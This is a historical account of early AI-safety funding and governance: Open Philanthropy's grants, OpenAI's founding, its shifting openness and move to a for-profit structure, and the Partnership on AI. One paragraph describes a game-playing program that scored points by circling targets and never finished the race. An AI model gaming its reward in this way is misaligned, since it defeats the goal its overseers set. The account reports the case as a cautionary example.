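Open Philanthropy spent part of that time testing the idea with outsiders. It asked 35 AI researchers it did not know well to talk, making a special effort to reach sceptics, and had spoken to 25 by May. About three-quarters were tenure-track academics or senior researchers in industry. Karnofsky met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, and most people seemed broadly supportive.

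These conversations are weak evidence that the field agreed with him. Several prominent researchers he thought likely to be highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had not spent much time on the question. The conversations do show that a funder could raise the subject with mainstream researchers without being ridiculed.

Karnofsky acknowledged that companies might end up doing all the necessary work themselves, that catastrophic accidents might prove easy to prevent, and that planning for such a distant technology might be futile. He also worried that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber", with its closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing its views. Daniel Dewey, who joined to run the AI programme, had worked at both FHI and FLI and had been a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Karnofsky cited these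 connections as a strength, and they did give Open Philanthropy good information about the small community it meant to fund. But his worry about an echo chamber was reasonable, because people in that community were poorly placed to say that the whole cause was a mistake.

### Where the money went

The grants that followed were mostly for technical research. The largest in 2016, about $5.5m, went to a new centre at Berkeley led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and MIRI received $500,000.

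Open Philanthropy made three small grants for policy and strategy work. In June, it gave George Mason University $277,435 over three years for the economist Robin Hanson to study scenarios for future AI (Open Philanthropy, *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios*). In November, it gave $199,000 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, for what *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016) describes as preliminary work on policy questions. The third grant was $32,000 for AI Impacts (*AI Impacts — General Support (2016)*, 2017).

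These three come to about $508,000, or 8% of the roughly $6.5m in all five grants. Strategy made up 23% of spending across the whole field that year, so Open Philanthropy, which had just called for more policy institutions, put a smaller share of its money into them than the field did. This was partly a matter of timing. When Karnofsky met Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation on 26 May, Open Philanthropy was in the early stages of working out how to support policy research, according to its notes, *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula* (2016). Six months later Eckersley was leading the project it funded. There were also few groups to give to. The largest, FHI, received £1.62m in early 2017, about four times the total of the three 2016 grants, though it did not spend all its money on AI strategy.

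### The dispute over early regulation

Karnofsky was also careful with policy grants because he thought they could do harm. He believed the AI systems of 2016 posed few risks and did a lot of good, so regulating them would probably slow down useful products or drive research underground or abroad. People he paid to think about misuse would have an incentive to draw attention to it, and that attention could lead to bad laws. It could also turn AI researchers who opposed regulation, including those whose help technical safety most needed, against the whole subject of risk. Larks, the donor who had complained about CSER's lack of publications, also worried that pressing for regulation could backfire.

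Karnofsky still saw a role for funders. He thought exaggerated press coverage had already made premature regulation a real possibility, so it would help to have credible institutions that could say when government should step in, even if for years they said it should not.

The Future of Life Institute (2017), by contrast, emphasized teaching policymakers about AI, so that any later rules would be constructive. It argued in July 2017 that problems which threaten all of society "can't be left to a small group of researchers", and it wanted to set aside whether regulation was good or bad. The two funders were fairly close on this, since an official who understands the technology is less likely to write the kind of law that Karnofsky feared.

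The sharper disagreement was over AI that was already in use or nearly so, which legal scholars were already considering how to regulate. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) treated autonomy, foreseeability and control as problems for regulators. Karnofsky's premise that existing systems pose few risks is least convincing for weapons, which are meant to kill people, and Asaro's call to prohibit autonomous weapons had little to do with superintelligence. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the programme that funded Asaro, so it was supporting a case for early regulation while its director warned against regulating too soon. The two positions are compatible if the rules are narrow, because a ban on automated killing need not slow down medical diagnosis or machine translation, whereas requiring a licence for all AI research could.

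Open Philanthropy's shortage of things to fund was temporary. In 2025, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, it committed $351m.

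## What were OpenAI and the Partnership on AI set up to do?

After his gift to FLI, Elon Musk joined other donors in promising a much larger sum to OpenAI. On 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) announced that it was a non-profit research company and that its donors had committed $1bn. Musk and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, were co-chairs. Ilya Sutskever directed research and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. The other donors included Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services.

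OpenAI promised only to "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, though it said it would share any patents with the world. It went further in its 2016 application to the US tax authorities, quoted in ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, stating that it intended to make its research freely available to the public, had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies and would play no part in developing commercial products. In a California filing, OpenAI (2017) added that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities as it went along.

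The announcement on OpenAI's website now says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which FLI posted on the day of the launch, reproduces the same sentence with the ending "as is possible safely". FLI had no reason to add "safely" to someone else's press release, so the original probably contained it.

### Wide access as a safeguard

OpenAI's founders had a theory of governance as well as a research plan. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", because it seemed safest for many people to have the technology. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles these messages and other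 correspondence released through OpenAI's blog and Musk's later lawsuit.

In March 2016, Brockman said that if many agents have about the same capabilities, they can keep any one bad actor in check, though he added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. This works only if the agents are roughly equal, defence isn't much harder than attack, and the balance forms before anyone gets far ahead.

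Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) questioned the last of these conditions in *Should AI Be Open?* He accepted that OpenAI's approach made most sense if AI improved gradually, since the main worry would then be who controlled it. But he argued that progress might come as a "hard takeoff", in which a system goes from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond any human within a month, too quickly for a balance of power to form. If safe systems were also harder to build than unsafe ones, freely shared code would help whoever had the most computers and the fewest scruples.

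*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* raises an objection that does not depend on a hard takeoff. It argues that published results could bring in less careful competitors, as Bostrom also feared, and that OpenAI's mere existence as a credible close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone.

The founders' emails give this argument some support. Musk wrote in February 2016 that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind", and that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wanted great urgency and a significant result within six to nine months, so he seems to have thought OpenAI was in a race. But the emails don't show that either laboratory cut safety work in 2016, and DeepMind would have had rivals at Facebook and Microsoft even without OpenAI.

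### What the founders wrote about openness

OpenAI's founders meant to spread the benefits of AI widely but leave the hardest decisions to a few rich men. Altman never planned to release everything, and his June 2015 proposal included an "ongoing conversation" about which work to make open source. A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it when it was unclear what would be good for the world. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Much of the philanthropic money for AI governance at the time also came from Omidyar and Moskovitz.

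In November Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. He wanted a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, who would then elect two outsiders. The tax filing for 2016, in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, lists three directors, none of them an outsider: Musk, Altman and Chris Clark, the chief operating officer.

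On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is blacked out sent Musk a link to Alexander's post and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever summarised the argument fairly and accepted much of it. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. The "open" in OpenAI, he explained, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to his message.

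The founders were willing to disclose part of this. When a fact checker from *Wired* asked in March whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted a reply, which Musk approved, saying that this was the best approach for now but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. The founders did not disclose how far openness served to attract staff, or that they already expected it to end. A researcher or donor who took the name literally was misled about that, though the policy was close to what Bostrom recommended a few months later.

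### Safety and policy work in 2016

OpenAI did little research on safety in its first year. Farquhar estimated that it spent $0.45m on that research, or 4% of the $11.2m it reported spending in 2016. The true cost per researcher was probably higher than Farquhar assumed, since Brockman's standard offer in February 2016 came to $300,000 in pay alone ($175,000 in salary and a $125,000 bonus). OpenAI paid star researchers far more, including $1.9m to Sutskever in 2016, which is more than Farquhar's estimate for all the AI strategy research in the world that year.

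A few people did the safety work. John Schulman, one of the founding researchers, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which came out in June. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, moved from Google to OpenAI that summer. In December Amodei and Jack Clark, a former journalist who handled policy and communications, described a small, harmless case of the kind of accident that Karnofsky feared. OpenAI had trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course and none for finishing. The program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never completed the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

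OpenAI did even less on policy. Brockman testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on AI in November, but OpenAI had no group like FHI's studying how states or companies should behave.

### The billion dollars

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100m. In November 2015 Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and suggested announcing $1bn. He promised to cover whatever the others did not provide.

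Donors gave $13.8m in 2016, or 1.4% of the announced sum. From 2016 to 2021 contributions came to about $133m. OpenAI (2024) put Musk's share at less than $45m and that of all other donors at more than $90m, while AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives $38m for Musk. OpenAI had said in its founding announcement that it would spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years, so low spending in 2016 was consistent with its plans. But the rest of the announced sum never came as donations. Altman had asked Musk in February 2016 for $20m a year for three years, according to a trial exhibit listed by Tech Emails. Musk gave well under that $60m.

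Musk blamed the other donors, according to notes that Brockman made in November 2017. He complained that he hadn't expected to provide 70% of the cash and that the website named people who had not contributed. The notes are Brockman's paraphrase, and they appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a post written to discredit Musk's case. The percentage is plausible, though. Contributions totalled $47m by the end of 2017, and 70% of that is $33m.

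OpenAI also sought computing power from Microsoft. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60m of computing for $10m over three years, on terms that included promoting Microsoft's products to other developers. Musk replied that this made him feel "nauseous". Within days Microsoft had agreed to drop the promotion and let either side leave at any time, and the revised deal was worth $50m. OpenAI had been founded to be independent of the technology giants, but it was still getting much of its most important resource, computing power, from one of them.

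### Open Philanthropy's grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30m over three years, almost sixty times the total of the three policy and strategy grants it made in 2016. If the first $10m arrived in 2017, it made up 30% of the contributions OpenAI received that year.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit of funding OpenAI to come from a close partnership, in which Karnofsky would join the board and help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It did not argue that OpenAI was short of money. If OpenAI might be among the first to build transformative AI, a small improvement in its behavior could matter more than a lot of outside research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to learn about the field from people working at its forefront.

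There were good reasons to doubt the grant. It would fund a laboratory that worked mainly on making AI more capable, so it could speed up the race whose effects Karnofsky wanted to soften. Open Philanthropy was also hardly an outside judge, since Amodei advised it while working at OpenAI. Karnofsky's worry about an echo chamber applied more to this grant than to any from the year before.

A board seat also gives its holder only as much influence as the board itself has. The tax filings from 2017 to 2021 list Karnofsky as a director. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined in 2021 and took part in the board's decision to dismiss Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. The board had the legal power to remove him, but he was back within days, and Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

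### From charity to company

OpenAI's non-profit form began to fail in 2017, when its leaders concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take billions of dollars a year in computing. That July, Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI": the best results each year, about eight times as many graphics chips, more staff, and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. The list did not include safety research. OpenAI had also moved from wide distribution to a plan for getting ahead of everyone else.

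Musk and the others agreed that they needed a for-profit company but not on who would run it. By OpenAI's account, he demanded majority ownership, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. The others refused because they thought no single person should control such a technology. He then proposed merging OpenAI into his carmaker Tesla, and left in February 2018. OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, which limited what investors could earn, in March 2019, according to its own timeline (OpenAI, 2024).

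In 2026 OpenAI's main business is a public benefit corporation, which must by law consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The original non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, formally controls it and in January held shares worth about $130bn. The two boards share all but one member, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, and the law does not require the foundation to give away a minimum share of its assets each year. The charity is far richer than anyone imagined in 2015, but it is hard to see how it could restrain the company when nearly the same people run both.

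Musk sued, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charitable purpose and enriched themselves. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury in Oakland took two hours to find that he had filed too late. The verdict did not settle whether the founders were free to change the charity as they did. The judge adopted the advisory jury's finding and dismissed his claims. Musk called this "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

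### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Google's subsidiary DeepMind announced a non-profit called the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. DeepMind co-founder Suleyman (2016) described it in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* as a forum for open discussion that would improve public understanding of AI and develop best practices for its hardest ethical questions. He and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft were the interim co-chairs.

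The Partnership's founders published tenets under which members would try to ensure that AI benefited as many people as possible, protect privacy and security, make systems reliable, and work towards AI whose operation people could understand. Members would also oppose uses of AI that violated human rights or international conventions. The Partnership said it did not intend to lobby governments.

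These commitments left members a great deal of freedom. The Partnership could bring rivals together, publish guidance and embarrass a company that ignored it, but it could not inspect a system, delay a product or fine anyone. The tenet on international conventions did not rule out the autonomous weapons that Asaro wanted to prohibit, because no convention banned them. The statement on lobbying made the Partnership less likely to become an industry pressure group, although each company could still lobby for itself. It also meant that the Partnership would not press for laws to back up its own tenets.

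The companies also paid for the Partnership, which gave it a reason to go easy on them. To guard against this, the founders promised outsiders as many board seats as the companies had. In January 2017 they named six outside directors, including Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union, the Berkeley law scholar Deirdre Mulligan and Jason Furman, who had been President Obama's chief economist. Apple joined the Partnership at the same time. With equal numbers, the outsiders could block a weak statement, but they could not make a company change a product. One of the six, Amodei, worked at OpenAI, which was also an AI developer, though still a non-profit.

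That May, FHI and CFI joined the Partnership, along with Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. This gave researchers on long-term risk a regular place to meet the companies they were writing about. Baidu, a search company from China, the country that most worried strategy researchers, joined in 2018 and left in 2020. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes.
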